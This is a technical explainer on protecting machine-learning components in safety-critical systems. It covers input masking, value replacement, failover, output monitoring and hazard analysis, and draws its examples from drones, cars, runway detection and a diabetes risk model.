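# Choosing safety mechanisms around a machine-learning component: input masking, value replacement, failover and output checks

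## What the mechanisms do and where they sit

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, a railway signal or a ventilator, is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers now put machine-learning models into such systems because a model trained on examples can do jobs that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. Every such model gives some wrong answers. Safety mechanisms are the parts engineers build around the model to keep those wrong answers from causing harm, without changing the model.

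Some mechanisms act on the model's inputs. Input masking keeps all or part of a reading from influencing the model, and value replacement replaces a missing or implausible value with a substitute. Others act on its outputs. Output range monitoring checks that an answer lies within limits, and output masking withholds an answer or removes some of the answers the model may give. Failover switches from the model to a backup function that does the same job, usually less well but more predictably.

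*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that shows why these mechanisms are needed. A model decides whether a drone may fly or must return to base by classifying atmospheric readings along the planned path as safe or unsafe. It was trained on examples labelled the same way, but very few of them come from air below freezing, and those few differ so much in their other readings that they offer little common pattern to learn. On a freezing day, the model may therefore classify conditions as safe when ice and a battery weakened by cold are about to bring the drone down.

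### Model errors and system hazards

*Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, defines a hazard as a condition of the system in which a harmful accident can happen. The model's wrong answer can lead to a hazard, but the hazard itself is a state of the whole system, such as a drone icing up in the air with people below. An accident requires a hazard, but a hazard does not always lead to an accident, since the iced drone may come down in an empty field.

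Many model errors never create a hazard. If the model answers "unsafe" on a mild, calm day, the drone stays on the ground and the operator loses a flight. But if the drone was carrying a defibrillator to a patient, staying on the ground is itself a hazard, so nobody can sort errors into dangerous and harmless ones by looking at the model alone. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), contrasts a car that misses a crossing pedestrian with one that takes a tree for a street lamp and drives as it would have anyway. It also cites work on obstacle detection in which the same error was a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A hazard can also arise without a model error, from a failed brake or a wrong assumption about the surroundings.

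Making a model more accurate is thus different from making a system safe. The textbook uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but raise the pressure at which it bursts and so make the explosion worse. A relief valve does more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls. Extra training is like thicker walls because it reduces the number of wrong answers but does nothing about those that remain.

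*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines a system as safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, falls below what society tolerates. George Pappas, who chaired the study committee, said at a webinar that machine-learning researchers "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent", while safety-critical systems call for an error rate of about one in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

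The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how aviation arrived at a figure of that size. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together was less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total operating hours. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. A camera model that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 predictions an hour, and at 97 percent accuracy more than a thousand of them are wrong. Most of these errors will do no harm, but accuracy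 doesn't measure how many will, which is what the aviation target limits.

Averages also don't show where the errors lie. A model that is right on every common case and wrong on every case in a group making up 1 percent of the data still scores 99 percent. Training tends to produce this pattern because, as the National Academies explain, statistical learning lowers the overall error rate by improving performance on common cases while worsening it on rare ones. The error rate then rises when the mix of cases changes, as when a medical imaging model trained at a university hospital is used on military veterans or rural patients. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, said that machine learning focuses on average-case accuracy, while safety engineering focuses on worst-case accuracy.

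### The path from sensor to actuator

The drone's thermometer measures the air temperature. The reading passes through an input check, then enters the model with the other readings. The model's answer passes through an output check and, if nothing stops it, reaches the flight controller and the motors, which are the actuators (the parts that act on the world).

Input masking and value replacement sit at the input check. Software there can test whether a reading has arrived, whether it is physically possible, whether it agrees with a second thermometer, and whether the training data covered such values. Output range monitoring and output masking come after the model. An output check could block a "safe" result whenever the air is cold and damp enough for ice. Failover needs a backup function, perhaps a short list of weather limits in ordinary code, that runs beside the model. A switch ahead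 of the motors determines whether the model or the backup controls them. Engineers can also store correct answers for inputs they know the model gets wrong, and use a lookup to bypass the model for those inputs only.

A monitor, a run-time check that determines whether to trust the model at that moment, can also watch other places. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, list the model's inputs, the environment, the model's internals and its output. Ferreira and colleagues add comparison with other sensors, such as checking a camera model's output against a laser scanner.

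A monitor's position determines what information it can use. A monitor on the inputs is independent of the model, so a separate team can build it, but it can't observe how the model responds. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) states that, unless the model can report its own failures, such a monitor must contain enough knowledge of how outputs depend on inputs to act when an input goes out of bounds. A monitor on the output doesn't need that knowledge because it checks the output against fixed criteria, but it has less information to use. The drone's model returns one of two words, both always within range, so a check on its output detects nothing unless the monitor also receives the temperature.

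### Detection and handling

Each mechanism has two parts: detection, which is noticing that something is wrong, and handling, which is what the system does next. Safety engineers have long treated the two separately, and ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, lists methods for them in separate tables, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes. Machine-learning research has concentrated on detection, and Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors don't cover handling.

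Flagging a bad output does not by itself keep a drone out of icing conditions. Ashmore and colleagues describe three possible replacements for a rejected output: the result of conventionally built software, a fixed safe value, or the model's last good output. Which one is suitable depends on the situation. The drone's last good output may be a "safe" from before the air cooled, so repeating it would reproduce the error the monitor caught. A fixed "unsafe" works well on the launch pad, where it only cancels one flight, but over a lake, where it means landing at once, it is dangerous. For cars, Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking may be dangerous on a highway, and that returning control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction.

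Time limits are also part of the design. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), detection is ineffective if the response comes too late to intervene safely. The paper recommends recording, for each monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who or what has authority to resolve the event. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a safe stop does not complete the task, so someone still has to decide whether the flight can resume.

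Some mechanisms appear to have no detection part because the detection happened during design. For example, engineers may permanently block an input after finding that it does more harm than good. Blocking the input then requires no run-time detection, so no flag will be raised if that finding was wrong.

### Four outcomes of a monitor

A monitor either intervenes or stays silent, and the model's answer at that moment is either dangerous or right. That makes four outcomes.

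| | Monitor intervenes | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer is dangerously wrong** | Detection: handling gets its chance | Missed detection: the error goes through |
| **Model's answer is right** | False alarm: the system loses service for nothing | Normal service |

Errors that are wrong but harmless fall between the rows. Stopping them costs service and gains no safety.

False alarms reduce availability, the share of time or cases in which the system delivers its intended service. Correct interventions also reduce it when the response is to stop. A monitor could avoid every missed detection by grounding all flights, but the drone would then be useless, and it could avoid every false alarm by never intervening. Ferreira and colleagues describe a milder case of excessive intervention, an emergency brake that relies on a simple laser and cannot tell pedestrians from moving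 vehicles. Stopping for every object it senses would badly reduce the car's availability. If a monitor has an adjustable threshold, a stricter setting usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor on a driving model in 100 difficult scenarios. The model failed without any outward sign in 31 of them, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. It raised no false alarms in another 100 scenarios of normal driving. These results are good, but the samples are small. At 95 percent confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as nearly one in five, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 percent.

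When dangerous errors are rare, even a 3 percent false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10,000 cases include ten dangerous errors. A monitor that catches 29 in 31 such errors would stop about nine of the ten, but at that false-alarm rate it would also interrupt about 300 cases in which the model was right. Operators who see about 30 false alarms for each real one have a strong motive to switch the monitor off.

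### A rare temperature and a broken thermometer

Suppose the drone's thermometer reads well below freezing. If the reading is correct, the model is the weak part, because it was trained on so little cold-weather data. If the day is actually mild and the thermometer has failed, the weak part is the input, and the model may be perfectly good. Ryan Conmy and colleagues make the same distinction in training data, between valid but unevenly distributed samples and corrupted ones.

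A broken thermometer and a true frost need opposite handling. When the thermometer is broken, value replacement makes sense, and the model can continue with a reading from a second sensor. When the frost is real, the reading should stand, and a backup function or a refusal to fly should replace the model's output. Substituting a typical value would be dangerous because it would hide the frost and lead the model to confidently output "safe". If an input check reports only "unusual value", the designer can't tell from that report which response is needed.

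A thermometer stuck at a mild value on a freezing day is even harder to detect, because the reading is present, possible and familiar. Ryan Conmy and colleagues had this problem with a medical data set: simple sanity checks could catch a negative body-mass index but not a value that was plausible and wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors into three kinds: those that check the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is specified to work), those that detect inputs unlike the training data, and those that detect signs that the particular model is about to fail. A true frost may pass the operating-domain check, if the specification allows winter flights, and still trigger a monitor that compares inputs with the training data. A stuck thermometer could get past all three kinds because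 every input looks ordinary, so detecting the fault requires an independent source of the temperature.

### When to protect the model instead of retraining it

The drone's problem could be fixed by collecting data from more winter flights and retraining, which is often the right choice where the data are easy to get. Protection is the better choice under three conditions, each illustrated by the drone.

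One condition for using these mechanisms is that the dangerous errors cluster. If they all occur at temperatures below freezing, for example, engineers can guard that region and leave the model alone elsewhere, once they have traced the hazard back to its data. If the errors are scattered evenly over all inputs, an input check has no specific region to guard, and a failover that covered them all would replace the model entirely.

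New data are also scarce. Icing conditions are infrequent, and collecting data in them puts drones at risk. The National Academies treat this as an ordinary design trade-off, in which the accuracy engineers demand of a model should reflect the cost of the data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of handling errors elsewhere in the system.

The remaining condition is that nobody can verify the model to the level the hazard requires. In 2025 the National Academies judged methods for proving properties of neural networks to be orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use. Testing does not fill the gap, because a team would need about three billion hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95 percent confidence that such failures occur less than once in a billion hours. A small monitor built from explicit rules is far easier to examine. *Safety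 design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that if the monitor is sufficiently independent of the model, the monitor takes over the integrity level (a standard's grade of required dependability) and engineers may treat the model as not safety-related.

The National Academies committee expected more of model builders, concluding that the models themselves must change so that they hold a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain. It also warned that a system that detects when the model has left that domain makes errors of its own if it depends on machine learning, as a camera-based fog detector does. The warning applies less to the drone, whose monitor can read a thermometer, than to a car that must recognise fog from images. Protection is most convincing when a simple measurement shows where the dangerous region begins.

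A team that chooses protection can still retrain later. Ferreira and colleagues recommend storing the inputs that a monitor rejects so that people can label them and add them to the training data. This works for photographs, which people can label at any time. If the monitor refuses a drone flight, however, the stored data shows the weather but not whether the drone would have returned.

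## Tracing a hazard to the data behind it

The drone example started with a known dangerous region, air below freezing. Most projects start with only a hazard, and engineers work back from it to the data. They first describe the hazard as a state of the system, such as a drone flying into icing air above people. They then identify the model output that contributes to it, here the answer "safe" for an unsafe path. Finally, they look for the inputs that lead the model to give that wrong answer. These inputs, which may be single values or combinations of values, form the hazardous data region. Engineers must find this region before they can guard against it with an input check.

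The last step is the hardest because nobody can read from a trained model's weights which inputs lead to a given answer. Engineers therefore also work forward from the data, listing its possible faults and checking whether each one could lead to the hazard. If a model can contribute to a hazardous event, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the team to understand every way it can do so, and whether and how the system can detect each one.

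According to Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, developers of machine-learning products rarely carry out a systematic hazard analysis because it is labour-intensive and depends on experienced safety engineers. The paper proposes that language models draft parts of the analysis while people check the critical steps. It is a position paper, so the saving in labour is expected but not demonstrated.

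### How an output contributes to a hazard

A model can be accurate and still dangerous, so searching for dangerous data by looking at what the model's test-set mistakes have in common misses some hazards. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) separates two limits that developers tend to merge. The first is the error at which an output stops counting as accurate. The second is the safety threshold, the error at which the output can push the whole system into a hazardous state.

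Suppose a lane-keeping model estimates the distance to the edge of the lane. Its developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 10 centimetres, the specification accepts errors of up to 30, and the car leaves its lane if the error exceeds 20. An error of 15 centimetres is then inaccurate but safe, while an error of 25 meets the specification but takes the car out of its lane. In a narrow lane through roadworks, where the car has only 5 centimetres to spare, an error of 8 is dangerous even though the estimate counts as accurate.

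Smith and colleagues combine this distinction with another, between performance similar to what the developers saw when validating the model and performance nobody anticipated. Together these give four hazard contribution modes, which the researchers illustrate with road vehicles and an unmanned aircraft.

| | Accurate output | Output in error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | The model correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but it is an old marking that no longer applies | Sensor errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts across it |
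| **Unexpected performance** | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as training rewarded it for doing, in a head-on encounter where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | The model misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

The hazards in the "accurate" column don't appear in a list of test errors. Engineers find them only by starting from the hazard and asking which outputs, including correct ones, could cause it. The row a hazard falls in affects the choice of protection. Smith and colleagues expect better training data and training objectives to deal with much of the expected kind, whereas handling the unexpected kind depends more on detection and recovery at run time. They offer the modes as a guide to thinking, not a complete list. Which row a case belongs in also depends on what the team has imagined, so a case moves from "unexpected"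 to "expected" once somebody has written it down.

### Guidewords applied to data

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, helps people imagine such cases. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s. A team takes each parameter of a plant, such as flow, temperature or pressure, and combines it with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, "reverse" and "flow" together describe product running backwards through a pipe. The team then discusses what could cause that, what would follow and what would prevent it.

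Data also flow, so the method applies to them with some changes of meaning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. The guide word "no", applied to the flow from camera to detector, means that the vehicle takes no action while the current pushes it off course. A brief loss of sensor data could cause this, and the remedies include a separate acoustic guidance system and keeping the largest safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. For permanent camera failure, the remedy is a health monitor that checks for blank images.

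They repeated the exercise on the model's development, where "less" means too little data and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They call a labelling mistake at that stage a latent hazard, because it can do no harm until it passes through the model to the hardware.

The quality of a HAZOP depends on the people who carry it out. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) adds that the number of combinations grows very quickly when analysts consider too many deviations or too much detail. For example, applying eight guidewords to 14,000 kinds of medical record produces 112,000 deviations to discuss.

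### The York diabetes study

Ryan Conmy and colleagues analysed a model that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of hypertension, for instance within the next six months. The clinician sees the prediction with an explanation, talks to the patient and decides on treatment. One hazard is a false "low risk" prediction, which leaves the patient untreated and exposed to heart attack or stroke. The other is a false "high risk" prediction, which may lead to medication the patient does not need, with side effects that range from dizziness to dangerous swelling.

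The training data came from a database of real patients in Bradford, England. It held more than 42,000 records with over 14,000 features, meaning kinds of observation or test result. For a typical feature, more than half of the values were missing. The team kept the 20 most frequently recorded features related to type 2 diabetes, estimated the missing values, trained the model and calculated how much each feature influenced its predictions. Body mass index (BMI) ranked first, and the team applied each guideword to it. These are four of the resulting rows, slightly shortened.

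| Guideword | Deviation in the training data | Cause | Effect | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No or not | No samples from an ethnic group | Few or no patients from that group | Model neither trained nor tested for a group with a higher genetic risk of hypertension | Expert review of the database; similar past cases shown to the clinician; talk with the patient |
| Part of | BMI missing from some records | Clinics record BMI inconsistently | Bias from the way of filling gaps; poor predictions at high or low BMI | A less biased way of filling gaps; better recording in future; similar cases; talk with the patient |
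| More | Too many patients with high BMI | Most patients examined had high BMI | Less accurate predictions at low BMI | Training samples from all ranges; expert review; similar cases; talk with the patient |
| Early/before, and more | BMI out of date by the time of diagnosis | Old database entries, or samples from the wrong part of a patient's history | Model underestimates the likelihood of hypertension | Training samples from close to the diagnosis; expert review; talk with the patient |

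In the "part of" row, every missing BMI in the database might be filled with the average, say 31. Patients with missing values then appear in the training data as 31, whether their real BMI is 20 or 45. The model learns less accurately what happens at both ends of the scale, and may rate a very heavy patient as "low risk". The hazardous data region is therefore very high or very low BMI. Although missing training values caused the problem, the system can recognise this region by an extreme input value, because the current patient's BMI is one of the inputs.

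The row on outdated BMI differs because the fault is in the training data. Suppose a patient had a BMI of 27 at an early visit, then gained weight and developed hypertension at a BMI of 33. If the training sample pairs the old BMI with the later diagnosis, the case counts towards 27 instead of 33. The model then learns too weak a link between a BMI of 33 and hypertension, and underestimates the risk for new patients with that BMI. Checking the date of a new patient's BMI does not help, since that value may be current. The table's remedy is therefore to choose training samples from close to the diagnosis.

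Cutting the features from 14,000 to 20 made the analysis possible, but it is also the analysis's main weakness. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might reveal causes of hypertension that nobody had considered. Selecting features by frequency makes this worse for safety purposes, because it excludes a test that few patients have had, even if the test matters greatly for those patients. The ranking also measures a feature's influence on all predictions rather than on the dangerous ones.

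Another limit is that sanity checks miss values that are wrong but plausible. If a nurse enters the height of an 80-kilogram patient as 1.65 metres instead of 1.56, the BMI comes out at 29 instead of 33. The team's clinical expert also pointed out that missing values can carry information, because a patient who skipped appointments may have been ill with something else.

Some of the mitigations are also hard to carry out. Manually reviewing a database of that size would need some automation, and showing clinicians similar past patients could compromise confidentiality. The study does not measure how much any mitigation reduces wrong predictions. It is useful because it connects each data fault to a patient and a remedy, which a single accuracy figure cannot do.

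### Searching for the boundary by simulation

A guideword table contains only what the people who wrote it thought of. Where a good simulator exists, engineers can search for dangerous conditions automatically. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes MLCSHE, a method that looks for the border between conditions that are mostly safe and conditions that are too often unsafe, called the hazard boundary. The team tried MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, in the driving simulator CARLA. They counted a run as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

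Each point in the search combines a scenario with a sequence of model outputs. Seven numbers describe the scenario, including the road, weather, time of day and pedestrian density. Another 22 describe simulated detections of up to two obstacles. Because the method doesn't run the real object detector, its results remain valid when developers retrain or replace the model.

Two nearly identical runs can end differently, partly because CARLA moves pedestrians at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore define a region as unsafe when the share of unsafe runs in it exceeds a threshold *p*, which they set at 10 percent. To judge how close a point lies to the boundary, the method takes the runs already simulated in its neighbourhood and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the unsafe share, from a lower limit *L* to an upper limit *U*. The score is

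score = max(|*U* − *p*|, |*L* − *p*|) / max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

and lower is better. If the interval runs from 5 to 15 percent, the score is 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.06. A point with few neighbours has a wide interval and so a poor score, which keeps the method from trusting thin evidence.

The search uses an evolutionary method. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of detection sequences, combines members of both for each simulation, and breeds new members from those that scored best. Splitting the problem gives each population a smaller space to search. Sharifi and colleagues compared this method with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm that breeds whole points. Each method had ten runs of about 1,300 simulations. The table gives the average number of boundary points found, counting only points that differ from one another by more than 20 percent of the greatest possible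 distance.

| Score a point must beat | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE finds about three times as many points as the genetic algorithm at the looser settings but none at the strictest. To beat a score of 0.01, the interval must stay within 0.9 percentage points of the threshold, which takes roughly 4,300 simulated neighbours, more than three times the entire budget. A score of 0.10 allows any interval between 1 and 19 percent, so about 43 neighbours can be enough. The method therefore gives a broad, rough map of the boundary. A more precise map would take much longer, since each simulation takes about five minutes.

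Sharifi and colleagues evaluated one driving system in one simulator, in city traffic. They counted boundary points but did not test whether a monitor built from them prevents collisions. They also concede that it is extremely difficult to explain why some scenarios lead to violations and others do not. The search identifies which detections are dangerous in which situations, but because those detections are invented, someone must still find out which camera images would make the real detector produce them.

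*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses that remaining part. Its method learns readable rules from records of when a perception model was and wasn't reliable. The rules link the failures to outside conditions such as weather and lighting. For example, a rule might be that detection is unreliable in heavy rain at dusk. A car with rain and light sensors can apply such a rule while driving, but it can't apply a list of 29-number points.

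### Failures in the pipeline that made the model

When engineers find a region where a model is weak, it helps to find the cause, since it may have produced other weak regions. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established method for finding causes of failure in manufacturing. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues applied it to building a model, which they divide into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the model in service. For each step they list possible failures, causes and remedies. The team rates each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

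One of their entries fits the drone closely. If data collection starts late or takes too long, the season may change and the model may learn from outdated conditions. The remedy is to state in the data request which seasons, places and weather the collection must cover. Another entry, on poor handling of missing values, describes the cause of the problem in the "part of" row of the diabetes table.

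The template works better as a checklist than as a measurement. On ten-point scales, a fatal failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 2 for detection scores 20, the same as a nuisance rated 2, 5 and 2. Some remedies also fit their failures poorly. The remedy for inadequate feature engineering is to document the transformations, which helps people find the fault later but does not prevent it. The original pipeline also began with the data request, so none of its eleven steps required a team to name the hazard first. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing system hazards, along with rating criteria for machine learning, and illustrated the additions with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

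### What the system can recognise while it runs

Guidewords, searches and pipeline analysis produce a mixed list of findings. A run-time mechanism can use a finding only if the system can recognise the dangerous case from information it has at that moment.

| What is wrong | Example | Can the system recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad source | A thermometer stuck at a mild value | Yes, with a second source or a fault signal; otherwise often not |
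| Bad value | A mistyped height | Yes if the value is impossible; if it is plausible, only by comparison with other information |
| Rare but true value | Air at −15 °C | Yes, the value itself is the sign |
| Combination of values | Air just above freezing and very damp, each common alone | Yes, if the system measures all the values and checks them together |
| Missing group | Patients from an ethnic group absent from the training data | Only if the system receives information that identifies the group |
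| Dangerous output | "Safe" for a flight through icing air | Yes, if the system has a limit or a second measurement to compare it with |

Rare but true values are the easiest to handle. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a machine-learning function for the take-off phase, specified for aircraft altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The surrounding software must then keep lower altitudes from reaching the model and handle them another way. Checking whether the altimeter reading is below zero is enough to identify them.

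The same take-off example contains two cases that look ordinary. In one, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The wrong value is well within the permitted range, so the model responds as if the aircraft were near the ground. Kaakai and colleagues call such data inliers and suggest comparing them with an independent input of a different kind. That input would have to come from a source without the same scaling error.

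In the other case, every value is correct, but the specification describes take-off by altitude and airspeed only, and the aircraft is flying in much warmer air than in the training data. The same airspeed and altitude now require a different response, and the system cannot detect this from those two values. Kaakai and colleagues call this novelty. They argue that if engineers could detect such data at run time, they would already have included the relevant quantity in the specification. The main defence is therefore to look for missing quantities during design, though the system may still catch the effect at run time if the model's output goes out of range.

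A patient group missing from the training data can pose the same problem. If neither the model's inputs nor the clinic's records include ethnicity, a rule that withholds predictions for an ethnic group absent from that data will never be triggered, because the system cannot identify the group's members. The team can collect the missing information by asking patients or adding a sensor, check the model's outputs instead of its inputs, or narrow the model's use so that the group no longer depends on it.

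Even careful work often finds no sign of a hazard in the data. Dario and colleagues use the term "data threats" for inputs that could make a model fail, and note that some faults don't correspond to any input. Inputs that trigger faults from the model's development are hardest to find when they lie within the operating domain and resemble the training data. A model may also handle a data threat well, so a region of inputs that looks dangerous needs testing before anyone builds a safety mechanism around it.

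### The record to carry forward

For each region that remains after this examination, the team needs six facts to choose a mechanism. The record for the drone and for a patient group missing from the diabetes data might look like this.

| | Drone in freezing air | Missing patient group |
|---|---|---|
| **Region** | Any point on the path below 0 °C | Patients from an ethnic group absent from training |
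| **Recognisable sign** | Temperature reading, confirmed by a second source | Recorded ethnicity; none if the clinic does not record it |
| **Frequency** | Share of planned flights, from weather archives | Share of the clinic's patients |
| **Model error there** | "Safe" when the path is unsafe | False "low risk", at an unknown rate |
| **Time available** | Minutes before launch; in flight, the time until ice affects the drone | The length of a consultation or more |
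| **Safe behaviour** | On the ground, stay there unless the cargo is urgent; in flight, turn back or land, depending on what is below | Show no prediction; the clinician decides without it |

Limited time rules out some mechanisms. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, points out that a monitor must meet its deadline using only onboard computers, while tracking both the model's output and the surroundings, including the weather and the paths of nearby vehicles. Waiting for another reading can work for a doctor checking blood pressure, but not for a drone with ice building up on it.

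How much a safety mechanism could help depends on how often the hazard occurs and how often the model misses it. Suppose 5 percent of planned flights pass through freezing air, and the model wrongly classifies a fifth of them as safe. One planned flight in a hundred is then exposed to the hazard. A rule that blocks every flight through freezing air would prevent this exposure, but it would block 5 percent of planned flights.

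The error rate is usually the least certain entry, because a lack of data is part of what makes the region dangerous. System builders who buy a model often have no access to its training or test data, as Sharifi notes, and must measure the error themselves. If they test the model on ten unsafe paths in freezing air and it makes no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. The record should therefore give the number of test cases next to the rate.

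## Blocking or masking inputs

Once engineers know which inputs are dangerous and how the system can recognise them, the most direct protection is to keep those inputs from reaching the model. "Masking" refers to three ways of doing this.

| | What the model receives | What the system does next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejecting a whole input** | Nothing | Gets the decision from another function, or stops | The air is below freezing, so the model does not run and the drone stays on the ground |
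| **Removing one feature or sensor** | The other readings, with a placeholder in the gap | Uses the model's answer, perhaps with less trust | The thermometer has failed, and the model runs on the remaining readings |
| **Hiding part of an input** | An image of the usual size with a region blanked out | Uses the answer for the visible part and treats the rest as unknown | A water drop covers one corner of a camera image |

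Rejecting an input prevents the model from giving a wrong answer, but whatever takes over must then do the whole task. Removing a sensor keeps the service running, but most models need a fixed number of inputs, so something has to fill the gap. When the system hides part of an image, it must pass the location of the hidden part to later stages, because the lack of a pedestrian detection there is not evidence that the area is empty.

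Engineers who remove a feature permanently can retrain the model without it, so no input is missing. The difficulties below arise when a source fails only some of the time.

### Checks on the readings

The simplest check tests whether a reading has the right type and lies within physical limits. It blocks a temperature of 900 °C but can miss a mistake in units. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. If the air is at −5 °C, which is 23 °F, such a module would read the temperature as 23 °C, and the check would accept it because 23 °C is within physical limits.

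A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the previous one. Air cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a drone climbing at 5 metres a second should record a drop of about 0.03 °C each second. A fall of 10 °C in one second almost certainly means a fault, unless the drone has just left a heated hangar, so the check has to take into account what the drone is doing. A constant reading during a long climb is also suspicious, but a faulty thermometer whose readings wobble around a mild value will pass.

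Comparing sensors catches some of what the first two checks miss. If two thermometers differ by 8 degrees, at least one is wrong, but the system cannot tell which. With a third thermometer, it can take a majority vote.

Checking the operating domain means comparing measured conditions with the limits in the specification. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that does this for a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. This check needs the aircraft's position and attitude, which on a real aircraft would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. The specification also excluded fog and rain, but the data set had no weather information, so the monitor could not check for either.

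### Out-of-distribution detection

The remaining check, out-of-distribution detection, compares an input with the training data instead of with written limits. The software scores how far the input is from that data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

Dario and colleagues used a simple monitor based on four properties of the training images: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the image is) and the amount of edges. For each property, they excluded the most extreme values, using a threshold such as 1 percent. The monitor flags a new image if any property falls outside the remaining range. Because it checks each property separately, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

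The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. For an input *x*, with μ as the average of the training data and Σ as the matrix that records how much the values vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose temperature and humidity had a correlation of 0.8 on the drone's training flights, so cold air was usually dry. A day that is 1.5 standard deviations colder and 1.5 standard deviations drier than average scores 2.5. A day that is just as cold but 1.5 standard deviations damper than average scores 22.5, although neither reading is unusual on its own. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of familiar days score below about 9.2. A threshold of 9.2 would pass the cold, dry day and flag the cold, damp one, which is also the day likely to produce ice.

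For images, engineers often calculate the distance using the model's internal features instead of the pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, which measures the distance to the nearest class the model knows. Dario and colleagues would class this as monitoring the model rather than the input, because a large distance may come from unusual data or from the model misreading ordinary data.

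Designers usually set the threshold by choosing how many familiar inputs the system can acceptably reject, without using any information about the model's mistakes. A threshold on single inputs can also miss slow change. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an agricultural robot among growing plants, where the monitor has to track the data over a longer period.

### Novelty and model error

A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and make a serious error on a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside its operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but hardly appears in the training data. A third sign may appear there often enough, but the model may still never have learned it. Comparing inputs with the training data is unlikely to catch this third case.

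In the runway experiment, the monitor based on four properties rejected nearly all images with mild random noise. It stopped every error the model made, but the model had handled 68 percent of all the images correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, the model failed on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor let through most of those failures (32.7 percent of all images).

The model failed on 20.2 percent of the uncorrupted test images. The monitor rejected 19.1 percent of these images, and the model was wrong on about 21 percent of the rejected ones, barely more than if the images had been rejected at random. So the monitor was good at detecting some kinds of image corruption but almost useless for detecting the model's ordinary mistakes.

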